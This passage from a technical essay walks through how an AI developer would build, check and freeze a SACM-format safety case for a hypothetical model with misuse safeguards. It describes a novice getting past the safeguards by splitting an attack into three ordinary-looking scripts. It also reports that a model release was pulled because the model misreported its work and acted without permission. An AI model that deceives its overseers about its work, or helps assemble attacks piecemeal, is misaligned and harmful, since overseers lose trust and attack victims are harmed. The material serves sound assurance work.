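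The outside tester's report, E3, has the same problem as E1, because the responses the tester graded, A3, all came from candidate 2. The developer can't use the new training to dismiss E3 and still rely on E1. It has to point L4 at C5 as well. If the tester's count is right, there is no margin to carry forward, and S would have to block 23 more requests with candidate 3 than it did with candidate 2.

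Whether C6 is true depends on what S reads. If S looked only at the customer's request, and refused it before M saw it, more training for M could make no difference. But suppose S also reads M's draft response and stops it if it looks dangerous. The developer tuned that filter on the older model's responses. Candidate 3 may write more code and less explanation, and a filter that relies on the explanation would miss some of the dangerous code. In that case, "S is the same" would be true but would not support C6.

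The developer might try a spot check by running candidate 3 on 100 requests picked at random from R. If S blocked all 100, the result would be encouraging, but weaker evidence than it sounds. If candidate 3 let through 21 of the full 1,000, just enough to make C2 false, a random sample of 100 would still miss all 21 about 11% of the time. R is small enough that the developer should probably run the whole test again. The expensive part is having people grade the responses, and the outside tester disputed that grading.

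The release could be a mistake even if C6 is true. If S lets through the same twelve requests as before but candidate 3 gives much better answers to them, C2 still holds but C1 may not.

Results from AISI in 2026 show how much two checkpoints with the same name can differ. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a range (a practice network for simulated attacks) where a complete attack takes 32 steps. One checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer one in 6 of 10. A claim that the model completes the attack less than half the time would have had some support from the older checkpoint's results but none from the newer one's.

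Ten attempts per checkpoint is a small sample. If the two checkpoints were equally good and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, the older one would have three or fewer successes by chance about 18% of the time. The results therefore don't prove that the newer checkpoint is better at attacking networks, but they are enough to make it hard to defend carrying the older figure forward without a new test.

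AISI's range measures what a model can do, whereas E1 measures what S blocks. To cover what candidate 3 can do, M's case would need another claim, C7, that when S fails to stop candidate 3, its answers are no more useful to novices than candidate 2's were. M would need to test C7, because the two weeks of training in programming could have made the answers more useful.

SACM's abstract Artifacts might have caught all this earlier. An author can mark an Artifact as abstract, meaning that someone still has to produce it. In OMG's example, a supplier and a certifier agree at the start that the supplier will keep a hazard log, a list of known dangers. The abstract record can also include conditions that the real one must meet. Before any testing, M's developer and a reviewer could agree on an abstract "blocking test report" with the condition that the tested candidate is the one proposed for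 release. E1 would not meet that condition. If the condition is an ordinary sentence, a person will have to check it, but the developer would have written it before knowing which result it wanted to keep.

### What counts as material help

Two careful people could disagree for months about what "material help" means in C1.

The terminology package can contain Terms, Expressions built from Terms, and Categories that group them, for example by project or by the standard they come from. For M, the developer creates a Term with the value "material help" and writes the definition in its description. The developer then writes C1 as an Expression, with the placeholder `$<materialHelp>$` in place of those two words. If C1 is typed as plain text instead, the file doesn't link the words to the definition, and a tool could find the claims affected by a new definition only by searching for the phrase.

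Suppose that in March the case defines "material help" as "help that at least halves the time a novice needs for any stage of an attack". The developer then runs a trial on a practice network. No novice finishes the attack, with or without M, but M cuts the typical time for the first stage from 14 hours to 6. In August, a new team lead changes the definition to "help that lets a novice finish an attack they could not otherwise finish". The trial result shows material help under the March definition, which makes C1 false, but not under the August definition, so C1 stands.

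Both definitions are defensible, but the wording of C1 is the same in March and August, so a reviewer who remembers approving it will probably approve it again. Comparing the two argument packages would show no difference, because the edit was in the terminology package. The new lead may have meant no harm. As models improve, a strict definition becomes harder to meet every few months, and there will always be a respectable reason to relax it.

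OMG added a controlled vocabulary so that a word would mean the same thing throughout a case, and the vocabulary does this well. If M's case had a similar claim about biological weapons, both claims could use the same Term, and nobody would have to compare their definitions. But editing that Term would then change the meaning of both claims.

Redwine's point about change history applies most to Terms. An Artifact has fields for a version and a date and can have Events, but a Term has none of these. The developer can make up for this by never editing a definition that a reviewer has seen, and instead creating a new Term and changing C1 to refer to it, so that the change appears in the argument package. Each Term also has an "origin" field that can point to another element, such as the Artifact record of a dated document of definitions. An external reference to a definition in a law or on a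 website is riskier, because its owner can rewrite it without telling the developer.

Definitions could also settle part of the dispute over E1. The developer may count a request as blocked whenever S steps in, while the tester may count it only if the user ends up with nothing useful. If each meaning had its own Term, 988 and 957 could both be correct. The developer would still have to decide which meaning to use in C2, and its own seems unlikely to fit, because C1 is about help.

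Translation can bring back the ambiguity. SACM lets an author store the same text in several languages, and the versions are supposed to mean the same thing. But a translator who puts "material" into German must choose between words closer to "substantial" and words closer to "noticeable", so German readers may review a different claim.

### Evidence records in version 2.4

The date field in E1's record is ambiguous. The 2.2 text describes it as the date on which the artifact was created, but the report dates from 7 August and its version 1.1 from 12 August. Martin complained in OMG's issue list that the date was undefined, and that authors had no way to refer to part of an outside document. The draft annex on moving from 2.3 to 2.4 addresses both problems. It renames the field "versionReleaseDate", so the date for A1 would be 12 August.

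The new name could mislead AI developers. In the record of release candidate 3, a reader could easily take "version release date" to mean the day the model went on sale, when it might be the day the engineers handed the candidate over for testing. The test date is still recorded in the Activity.

The annex adds two fields for locating evidence. The first, externalDocumentIRI, holds the address of the outside document. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Base Classes*, another marked-up draft, describes an IRI as a web address that can use international characters. In version 2.3, the developer needs a separate Resource and a relationship to record where a file is. The second field, internalReference, identifies a part of the document. If E1 is sixty pages long and the count of blocked requests is on page 23, this field can hold that page number. The annex doesn't specify a format for these references,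 so one developer might use page numbers and another section headings. A page number could also become wrong if someone corrects the report.

The draft would also make an Artifact a kind of ArtifactReference. An author could then draw an evidence link directly from the record, whereas version 2.3 requires a separate pointer in the argument package. This would save a step, but E1 and A1 could become a single element. A developer who wanted to share the argument but withhold the test details would then have to separate the two more carefully.

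The draft rule that lets a claim point to its subject might help most with the wrong-candidate problem. C2 would point to the record of candidate 3. If the developer had also linked E1's test to candidate 2, a program could compare the two links and report the mismatch without anyone having to notice it first.

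## From the argument to the release decision

M's developer could produce a SACM file that passes every format check and still not know whether to release M. In version 2.2, OMG describes each argument as one a stakeholder offers "for consideration" and leaves others to decide whether to accept it. Version 2.3 appears to keep this limit, since none of OMG's listed changes affects it and the clause "Arguments as asserted positions" is still in the table of contents. A tool conforms to 2.3 if it can import and export valid files, regardless of the quality of the arguments in them.

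### Four missing premises

The argument about M ends at C1, the claim that M with safeguards S gives novices no material help with serious cyberattacks. The developer has to supply at least four more premises to get from C1 to a decision to release M.

| Premise | What M's developer might write |
|---|---|
| Risk threshold | M may add at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a serious cyberattack by a novice |
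| Rule for open or defeated claims | We will not release M while C1 depends on a claim that is defeated or needs support |
| Level of confidence | We must be at least 90% sure that the risk is below the threshold |
| Decision-maker | The head of safety decides and signs the decision |

The threshold and the level of confidence are easy to confuse. A developer might estimate the risk from each of two models at 1 in 2,000, but be 95% sure that the first model's risk is below the threshold and only 60% sure that the second's is. Under the rules above, the developer could release only the first model.

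C1 doesn't contain a number, so the developer also needs a claim that connects "no material help" to "1 in 1,000". Developers' public thresholds are often in words too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* takes "safe enough" to mean that a system "does not pose unacceptable risk", so someone still has to decide what is unacceptable. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with "High" capability, its label for models that could amplify existing routes to such harm. Two honest reviewers could read the same test results and disagree about whether the safeguards meet that standard.

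A capability threshold determines when a developer has to make a safety case, but not how much risk the case may leave. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI's leaders want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Even with a perfect measure, a model just below the threshold with no safeguards could be more dangerous than one just above it with good safeguards.

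The developer can store most of these premises in SACM as claims, which lets reviewers challenge them. "Release M" is an instruction, not a claim, so the developer could add the claim "M meets our conditions for release" above C1 and record the decision itself as a dated, signed artifact.

### What templates put at the top

Developers can start the top of the argument from a template. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a template as a reusable blueprint that arranges claims, arguments and evidence for a particular kind of system. Published templates for AI differ mainly in the grounds they provide for believing that a model won't cause harm.

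An inability argument is the claim that the model could not do the harm even if someone asked it to. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on safeguards, which users may find ways around, but it stops being true as models improve. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's whole practice attack in some attempts, so nobody could use this argument for that model and that kind of network.

A developer in that position can concede that the model might be able to help an attacker but argue that safeguards against misuse stop it from doing so, as M's developer does. This argument requires evidence about both the model and the people trying to get around the safeguards, so M's case needs C3 and C4.

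Other developers argue by comparison. Lee and colleagues note that many AI systems have no stable right answer to test against, so their developers claim that a system is "no worse than baseline". The baseline may be a human process or older software that nobody certified. In the paper's case study, an AI system evaluates tenders for a government, and the obvious baseline would be the officials who did the job before.

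Comparing a new model with a baseline is riskier when the baseline is the developer's last model. If each release is allowed to give novices 2% more help than the one before, the tenth could give 22% more than the original and the thirty-fifth about twice as much, even though every release passed. A fixed baseline would prevent this.

Comparison with the last model is more useful as a reason to stop a release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, about why the company dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and more willing to go ahead with a task without permission. OpenAI could see that the model had got worse without knowing exactly how much deception is acceptable.

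Some templates have a broader top claim. Lee and colleagues describe a pattern by Porter and colleagues that starts from ethical principles such as fairness and transparency. The University of York's BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument also covers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy. With such a claim, M's developer could weigh the harm that S prevents against its effect on security staff whose legitimate questions it blocks. C1 leaves out that effect, so a version of S that refused every request would fully support C1.

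### An inability argument in SACM

Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for cyber inability arguments in CAE. As Lee and colleagues describe it, tests of what the model can do are a central part of the argument. Suppose M's developer also has a smaller model, N, which it wants to release without safeguards. A simple inability argument for N, translated into SACM, might look like this:

| Part in CAE | Content for N | SACM element |
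|---|---|---|
| Top claim | N1: N gives novices no material help with serious cyberattacks | Claim |
| Sub-claim | N2: A model that could give such help would complete at least one task in test set T | Claim |
| Sub-claim | N3: N can't complete any task in T, even with good tools and prompts | Claim |
| Argument | Why N2 and N3 lead to N1 | AssertedInference, with an ArgumentReasoning |
| Evidence | Report of N's attempts at T | ArtifactReference, with an AssertedEvidence link to N3 |

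The translation makes it easy to see that the report supports N3 but nothing supports N2, so the developer has to find evidence for N2 or label it as assumed. N2 is also the harder claim to defend, because the tasks in T are proxies, simpler exercises that stand in for real attacks. A model might fail all of them and still be good at something T leaves out, such as writing convincing emails to steal passwords.

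SACM splits a Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) argument into two elements. The AssertedInference links the supporting claims to the conclusion, and the ArgumentReasoning explains why they support it. A reviewer can mark only the AssertedInference as defeated, so a rejected explanation may stay in the file with no label showing that it was rejected.

The translation also loses the type of reasoning used in each step. Lee and colleagues classify arguments by type, such as comparative or risk-based, and by logic, such as deductive or statistical. If N2 and N3 are true, N1 must be true, whereas in M's case C2 and C3 only make C1 more likely. Version 2.3 stores both steps as an AssertedInference, so a reader can't tell from the element which step is a proof and which is a judgement. The developer can explain the difference in words or attach its own tag, but another company's software won't be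 able to interpret the tag. OMG lists support for deductive, inductive and other types of logic among the proposed additions for version 2.4.

A template's blanks are easier to express in SACM. Its abstract claims, like the abstract artifacts in M's case, let an author write the general form once and fill in the details for each model. But a template may also set standards for the evidence, for instance that the testers must have tried hard to get the model to perform as well as it can. SACM can record that requirement as text, but a person has to judge whether the testers met it.

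### Confidence in the claims

N's developer might believe N3 firmly and N2 only slightly, and whoever approves the release should know this. K1 records confidence in the link from E1. The developer could also write K2 about C2, "We are 95% sure that C2 is true", and a reviewer could ask how the developer arrived at 95%.

A statistical confidence level would be a poor answer because it accounts only for chance in which requests were sampled. If R were a random sample of what novices will ask, 12 failures in 1,000 would make the developer 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 2%. But R may be a bad sample, or the graders may have counted wrongly, and in M's case those are the larger doubts.

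The developer then has to combine its confidence in several claims into confidence in C1. The obvious method is to multiply. Suppose it is 95% sure of C2, 85% sure of C3 and 80% sure of C4, and thinks that if all three are true, C1 has a 90% chance of being true. Suppose also that the three claims are independent, meaning that finding one to be false wouldn't change the odds for the others. The calculation is then:

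```
0.95 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.58
```

A decision-maker who took 58% as the chance that M is safe would probably refuse the release, but that reading would be wrong.

The claims are unlikely to be independent. A team in a hurry may both choose a poor test set and respond slowly to bypasses. Without assuming independence, the chance that C2, C3 and C4 are all true could be from 60%, if no two fail together, to 80%, if their failures overlap as much as possible. Multiplying by 0.90 gives a range of 54% to 72%.

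This range is the probability that C1 is true and all three premises hold. The probability of C1 alone can be higher, because C1 could be true even if a premise failed. For example, engineers might take a week to fix a bypass that no novice ever finds. If C1 had a 50% chance of being true whenever a premise failed, its probability under independence would be 0.58 + 0.35 × 0.5, or about 76%.

Multiplying probabilities also penalises detail. An author who breaks a claim into ten parts, each 95% certain, gets about 60%. A less careful author who leaves the same claim whole might write 95%. The more detailed case looks worse, even though its readers can see more of what might go wrong.

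When several pieces of evidence support the same claim, multiplying their chances of error can make a case look too strong. Suppose M's developer runs two blocking tests, each with a 10% chance of passing a version of S that doesn't work. If the tests were independent, the chance of both passing it would be 1%. But if both use R, and there is a 5% chance that R is bad enough to make both pass it, the chance is at least 5%. Adding a third test that uses R would hardly reduce that chance.

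Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in an inability argument about cyber misuse and found it difficult. They used a Delphi method, in which a panel makes estimates, compares reasons and revises, with language models in place of human experts. They propose this to make the estimates easier to reproduce and inspect. But a reproducible estimate can still be wrong, and models with similar training may make the same mistakes, so agreement among them could be another case of false independence.

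Barrett and colleagues also found that producing estimates can improve the safety case, and they propose a way to decide which doubts to investigate first. For M, for example, raising confidence in C2 from 95% to 99% would lift the product from 58% to 61%, while raising confidence in C4 from 80% to 95% would lift it to 69%. The developer should therefore spend its next month collecting real questions from novices instead of testing S on R again. This would probably still be the better choice if all the original percentages were a little wrong.

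The person who approves the release will probably find a sentence about the weakest premise more useful than the product, because anyone can ask a sensible follow-up question about such a sentence. M's developer could write: "We don't know whether our test questions resemble what novices will ask, and if they don't, our other evidence probably won't reveal it."

### Who accepts the case

Someone still has to read that sentence and say yes or no. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, a training stage in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. OpenAI admits that it is hard to make such a safety case as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity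 that nobody designed.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the process in detail. The documentation has to cover how the developer trains the model to behave as intended, keeps it inside its test environment, and monitors it during the run. A second person looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case, and OpenAI counts safety in performance reviews.

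The approval is also conditional. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, OpenAI plans to pause every affected run immediately. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. M's developer could copy this by listing, next to each important claim, the discovery that would make it withdraw M. For C3, that might be a bypass still open after 72 hours.

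OpenAI's process supplies one of the four missing premises well, because it names the people who decide. The dissent report gives them objections to consider. But neither 卜 nor thezvi reports a rule for unresolved objections, a numerical risk threshold or a required level of confidence, so each leader presumably applies their own standards. When each leader has a veto, the most cautious one sets the standard, which is reassuring unless they are all under the same pressure to keep up with competitors. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold all the power. He thinks the full list would be "miles ahead" of current practice but still not a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, partly because he distrusts arguments that work through a list of known risks.

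According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't settle who should approve a release. By November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced. It also described a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and from there to outside users. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the company's conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A safety review need not involve a full safety case, and saying that these bodies "may" review or oversee the conclusions is a weaker commitment than giving them a veto.

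Under the 2025 framework, the advisory group assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. M's developer should likewise record separately who recommended the release and who decided on it. If the file names only the group that recommended the release, its members can all later say that someone else made the decision.

thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026 and expects their work to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers. Such statements could be used as claims in an argument package. A favourable report from Apollo would be evidence for a claim, but someone at OpenAI would still have to accept the case.

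### A release check for M

The remaining premise is the rule for open or defeated claims, and software can do much of the work here because SACM stores the status of every claim and link. M's developer could adopt this check:

1. C1 does not depend on any claim or link that is defeated or needs support.
2. For every assumption, a named person has signed to accept the risk that it is false.
3. Someone other than the author has ruled on every counter link and given reasons.

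To find what C1 depends on, a program starts at C1 and follows the links backwards. Version 2.3 has no field for a signature, so the developer has to build one from a claim and a document:

```
<claim id="C4" assertionDeclaration="assumed" metaClaim="K3">R represents what novices would ask</claim>
<claim id="K3">The head of safety accepts the risk that C4 is false</claim>
<assertedEvidence id="L7" source="E4" target="K3"/>
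```

E4 points to the signed memo. The program can confirm that K3 and E4 exist, but only a person can tell whether the head of safety understood the memo when signing it.

With candidate 3 as the release candidate, M fails the check in four places:

| Element | Problem | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| C6: S lets through at most 8 more requests than before | Needs support | Run the whole blocking test again on candidate 3 |
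| C7: candidate 3's answers are no more useful to novices than candidate 2's | Needs support | Compare the two candidates' answers |
| C4: R represents what novices would ask | Assumed, with no signature | Collect real questions, or have the head of safety sign |
| L4: the outside tester's count | Nobody has ruled on it | Have the same tester grade the new responses |

This is a good result, because all four are real problems and each has an obvious next step.

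Suppose the developer runs the test again on candidate 3 and counts 993 blocked requests. The outside tester counts 984, so both agree that S blocks at least 98%. The new report supports C2 directly, so the developer removes C5, C6 and the links that carried the old result forward, including L4. The developer also compares the two candidates' answers and finds no difference in how useful they are. The head of safety signs for C4. M passes the check, and the developer releases it.

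A novice then asks M for a script that lists the computers on a network. Next he asks for one that tries a list of passwords, and then for one that copies files to another machine. IT staff ask for such scripts every day, so S allows all three requests. The three scripts together make up most of an attack, and M helps him combine them.

C2 is still true because every request in R was harmful by itself and S blocks nearly all of those. C3 is also true, since nobody has reported a bypass and S is working as its designers intended. C4 and C1 are false. The signature shows who accepted the risk but did not reduce it.

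The check made this mistake easy because signing the memo took a minute, while collecting real questions from novices might have taken a month. A stricter version would require the signer to explain why the developer can't get evidence and what would happen if the assumption were false. The head of safety would then have had to write something like "If novices ask in a different way, S may not stop them", and might have hesitated.

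A developer could also pass by never looking for problems. L4 exists only because M's developer hired an outside tester. A competitor who hired nobody would have no counter links and so would meet the third condition. As a remedy, OpenAI's dissent report suggests not running the check until someone outside the team has tried to refute the argument and has entered each objection as a counter link. An experienced dissenter would have had a fair chance of thinking of the three scripts, though no process can guarantee that.

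A claim with weak evidence can also pass the check. C3 rests on a drill with only two bypasses, but the developer is willing to defend it, so the claim is marked as asserted and passes. A fourth condition could require a recorded confidence level, with reasons, for every claim that C1 depends on, and require that the few claims with the lowest confidence go to the decision-maker.

Lee and colleagues imagine a "validator" that government bodies or accredited third parties would use to examine a safety case for completeness and consistency. It could include a check like this one, and an outside body would have less reason than the developer to relabel an inconvenient claim. The check would still depend on the labels people had chosen. If M fails, the developer has good reason to hold it back, but if M passes, the head of safety still has to read C4 and decide whether to believe it.

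## Freezing the case at release

After the novice's attack, investigators would want to see the safety case as the head of safety approved it. By then the developer may have edited it many times. It will have added the three scripts to the test set and may have reworded C4. Unless the developer kept an unchangeable copy from the day of the decision, investigators would struggle to establish what the head of safety knew when signing for C4.

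That copy is the frozen case. The developer keeps editing the working version, called the living case, as it runs new tests and finds new problems.

A version number doesn't freeze a case, because someone can correct a figure in version 3.0 without changing the label, which leaves two different documents called version 3.0. A summary report can't replace the frozen case either. Defence Standard 00-56, the UK Ministry of Defence's main safety standard, treats the safety case report as a separate document that summarises the arguments and evidence in the safety case. A report on M might give the 98% figure and leave out that C4 is only an assumption.

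The frozen case is similar to what engineers call a baseline. ISO 10007, the international guidance on configuration management, uses the term for information about a product that is approved at a point in time and serves as the reference for later work. People can still change the product after the baseline is set, and they can compare each change with it.

### What SACM records about a release

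OMG notes that suppliers need their own assurance case to justify release and deployment. But SACM has no way to mark a case as the one used to justify a particular release. The table compares what M's developer needs with what the SACM 2.2 specification provides.

| What the developer needs | What SACM 2.2 has | What has to come from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date of each piece of evidence | Optional fields on an Artifact | A company rule that makes them compulsory |
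| Version of the case itself | No field on a package | An agreed tag or file name |
| History of changes | Dated Events for artifacts | A change log for claims and links |
| A way to identify one claim among all cases | An optional identifier, unique only within one model | The identifier together with the hash of the file |
| Proof that nobody has changed the file | Nothing | A hash |
| Proof of who approved it | Nothing | A digital signature |
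| "Released" status | Nothing | A register of releases |

The developer could try to record the missing status as an Event. OMG suggests Events for an artifact's review and release dates, so an Event called "released" would be valid. But SACM's relationships between evidence records can't connect an Event to a package, so the developer would first have to create an Artifact to represent the case file. A TaggedValue, a name and a value that an author can attach to any element, is simpler. With either method, another company's software won't be able to interpret "released", and anyone who can edit the file can add the same word.

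Version 2.3 seems to leave these gaps open, since OMG's summary of its additions covers none of them. *SACM 2.3 RTF*, the list of issues behind that revision, includes repairs to the standard's machine-readable files, one of which lacked a tag and used an old version of XMI. The drafts for 2.4 don't fill the gaps either. OMG's list of changes from 2.3 includes no hash, signature or released status. The drafts do let several elements share one named value, so the developer could attach a single release tag to everything in the case, but the tag would still be ordinary text.

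### Preparing the copy

Suppose the head of safety is due to decide on candidate 3 on 14 September 2026. The evidence for C2 is now E5, the developer's new test report with 993 blocked requests, and E6, in which the outside tester counts 984.

The developer starts with the citations, such as the asCited claim that stands for C3 in the security team's package. If the developer copies only the release case, the security team can change the meaning of the copy without editing it. For example, if engineers needed 90 hours to close a bypass in October, the team would mark C3 as defeated. Anyone who then opened the September case would see a defeated claim beneath C1 and might think the head of safety had ignored it.

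To prevent this, the developer copies the security team's package as it stands on 14 September and points the citation at the copy. If that package cites others, the developer has to copy those as well, until no citation leads outside the frozen case. Replacing "asCited" with the status C3 has that day would be quicker, but the file would no longer show that the claim came from the security team.

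The evidence needs to be frozen too, so the developer stores a copy of E5 with the case. It should also copy the test set R and M's 1,000 responses, because the tester may want to grade the responses again. R is a list of requests for help with cyberattacks, so the developer will want to store it under tighter access controls than the rest.

Next, the developer checks that the evidence is about the system it will launch. Suppose S gives each request a risk score from 0 to 1 and refuses anything above 0.70. After the test, IT staff complain that S keeps refusing their legitimate requests, and the support team raises the limit to 0.80. The weights are the same and everyone still calls the safeguards S. But S now lets through some requests that it refused during the test, so E5 is no longer evidence about the system that customers will use. To catch this, someone has to compare the settings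 file from the test with the one for the launch.

The developer should also freeze the record of unresolved disagreements. It and the outside tester still disagree about nine responses, which don't affect C2 today. If a later case raises the figure in C2 to 99%, the developer's count would pass and the tester's would fail, and reviewers will want to know that the dispute already existed at this release.

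SRI, a California research institute, outlines a stricter approach in its material on Assurance 2.0, a method for building assurance cases. Authors have to refute every doubt about a case or accept it as a residual risk, and a "sentencing statement" may then justify the decision to deploy. In M's case, one doubt is that C3 rests on a drill with only two bypasses. Nobody has refuted it, so under this approach the head of safety would have to explicitly accept it as a residual risk. SACM 2.3 has no label for residual risks, but the developer can write the doubt as a claim about C3 and attach it with metaClaim, as it did with the signature for C4.

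Removing doubts from the case before freezing it would be a mistake, though there will be some pressure to do so because outsiders may read the file one day. Even from a selfish point of view, a head of safety who accepted a written doubt is in a better position if C3 later fails than one who appears never to have heard of it.

### Links to live pages

If a frozen case links to a live page, the evidence can change even though the file doesn't. Suppose part of the evidence for C3 is the address of a dashboard that shows the slowest fix in the past 30 days. On 14 September it shows 61 hours, and in late October it shows 90. The address in the file is the same, so the hash is the same, but a reader who follows the link in late October finds evidence against C3 that didn't exist when the head of safety approved M.

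The error can also make the frozen case look better than the one the head of safety approved. If the dashboard had shown 90 hours in September, it might show 40 by November, because the slow fix would have dropped out of the 30-day window.

The developer should export the figures behind the dashboard, along with the time of the export and the rule that selected them, and use that file as the evidence. A screenshot is better than nothing, but it wouldn't show whether the dashboard had left out a slow fix. The dashboard's address can stay in the case as a Note, SACM's class for comments, so readers can find the current figures without taking them for evidence.

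The drafts of version 2.4 let evidence records and citations point outside the file, which would make live links more convenient and so probably more common. A comment in OMG's draft describes giving one element several addresses, perhaps on different servers, in order of preference. Two reviewers could then open the same frozen case and receive different copies of a claim it cites.

### The release manifest

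Once the copy is complete, the developer lists every file in a manifest, with a hash for each. The manifest also covers the system itself, because a perfectly preserved argument is of little use if nobody can tell which model it was about. Part of M's manifest might look like this, with invented hashes cut short:

```
Release:  M, candidate 3, through the API with safeguards S

case/release-case.xml             9c41e7...
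case/security-team-package.xml    02bd5a...
case/as-reviewed.pdf              f7703c...
case/sacm-definition.xml          51a8e0...
evidence/E5-blocking-test.pdf     c3196b...
evidence/R-requests.txt           8e54d2...
system/weights-001-of-400         40fa97...
system/system-prompt.txt          b62e18...
system/safeguard-settings.json    1d09c5...
```

SHA-256, a common hashing method, produces a 64-character hash from a file of any size. Changing one letter in the file changes the hash completely, and no one knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. To check the frozen case, a reviewer recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list.

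Two of the files under "case" are there because of gaps in SACM. The standard doesn't store diagram layouts, so as-reviewed.pdf preserves the pages that the head of safety read. The definition file is the machine-readable version of SACM that the developer's tool used. It is included because OMG has had to repair such files before, and a future tool might reject a case that followed an older version.

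The weights are too large to keep inside the case. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each has about two terabytes of weights. A computer that hashes a gigabyte per second would need a little over half an hour to hash them, which is much less time than the tests take. Developers usually split weights into many files, and each file needs its own line in the manifest.

The system prompt is the text that the developer places before every conversation to instruct the model. Both the system prompt and the safeguard settings can change how M answers a request about passwords without any change to the weights, so C2 depends on both. If the hash of either file on the running system differs from the one in the manifest, the frozen case was made for a different configuration.

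The developer may not hold files for every part of the system. For example, S might send each request to a filter run by another company, which could retrain it overnight. The developer can record the filter's version name and ask for notice of changes, but it can't compute a hash. It should add a claim that the filter has not changed since the test and mark that claim as assumed, so that the weakness is visible in the argument.

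### Hashing an XML file

XML causes a particular problem, because two files can contain the same case and still have different hashes. One tool might write the first of these lines and another tool the second:

```
<claim id="C4" assertionDeclaration="assumed">R represents what novices would ask</claim>
<claim assertionDeclaration='assumed' id='C4'>R represents what novices would ask</claim>
```

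Two lines of XML that differ only in attribute order and quotation mark style mean the same thing to XML software, but their hashes differ. Canonical XML, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, removes differences like these by putting attributes in a fixed order and using double quotation marks, so both lines become identical before hashing.

Canonicalization doesn't remove every harmless difference. If a tool gives each element a new identifier when it saves the file, or writes C4 before C2, the canonical versions will still differ. The developer should therefore hash the exact file that the head of safety approved and keep that file. A hash of the canonical version is also useful to a reviewer who has opened the case in another tool, saved it and wants to know whether anything important changed.

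### Signing and storing

Hashes alone can't stop the owner of the case from changing it undetected, because someone who edits the argument can compute a new hash and update the manifest to match. The head of safety therefore signs the manifest digitally with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to exactly that manifest. Because the manifest contains the hash of every file, one signature covers the whole case and the system.

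The signature can't go inside the case, because a file can't contain its own hash. Adding the hash would change the file. Neither can the record of the decision, if it identifies the case by its hash. In SACM, one assurance case package can contain another and treat it as evidence, so the developer can put the frozen case inside an outer package with a record of who recommended the release, who decided and when. The head of safety then signs both that record and the manifest.

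A signature doesn't prove when someone made it. In December the head of safety could sign an improved case and date it 14 September. To rule this out, the developer can send the hash of the manifest to an outside timestamping service, or to its auditor, on the day of the decision. The 64-character hash reveals nothing about the argument, but the recipient can later use it to confirm that the manifest existed by that date.

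Finally, the developer stores the files on a system that prevents anyone from changing or deleting them for a fixed period, and keeps another copy in a different place. The period should extend well past the model's time in use, because people may ask about M even years after the last customer has stopped using it, particularly if its weights have leaked.

### Changes after release

M and the world around it keep changing after the release, so the developer needs to know which changes undermine the frozen case. A program can help by following SACM's links forward from whatever has changed.

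| Change | Where tracing starts | What the developer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices a misprint in E5 | E5 | The count was right, so C2 is unaffected |
| The support team raises the filter's limit from 0.70 to 0.80 | Safeguard settings | E5 no longer supports C2 for the running system |
| Engineers take 90 hours to close a bypass | C3 | C3 is false, so C1 loses one of its premises |
| A novice combines three ordinary scripts | C4 | C4 is false, and so is C1 |
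| A thief publishes M's weights | Nowhere | C1 covers only the API, so it could still be true while the danger grows |

Tracing tends to flag more elements than a change really affects. Every element is in the case because it supports C1 in some way, so a program that follows the links to the end will report C1 as affected by any change, including the misprint. Someone has to check each link and decide where the effect stops. If the tester finds two more failures in the old responses, the count falls from 984 to 982, and the effect stops at C2, which needs only 980.

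It can also find too little. No element of M's case is about theft, so a program has no element to start from when the weights appear online. The same would be true if another company released a tool that combined M's harmless answers into an attack. The developer has to watch for such events separately and ask whether the case should have included them.

The three scripts show that the September case has failed. The developer suspends access to M and builds a new version of S that analyzes all of a customer's requests together. It marks C4 as defeated in the living case, writes a test set that includes multi-step attacks, and repeats the release check. If M passes, the developer freezes a new case and includes the hash of the September manifest in the new manifest, so that reviewers can trace the releases back in order.

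The developer leaves the September case unchanged, because even writing "withdrawn" on it would change its hash. A separate register lists each frozen case with its current status, and anyone who receives an old case should check the register before relying on it. The developer may want to cite the September case in the new one, for instance as evidence for a claim about how the earlier test set went wrong.

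### Dynamic safety cases

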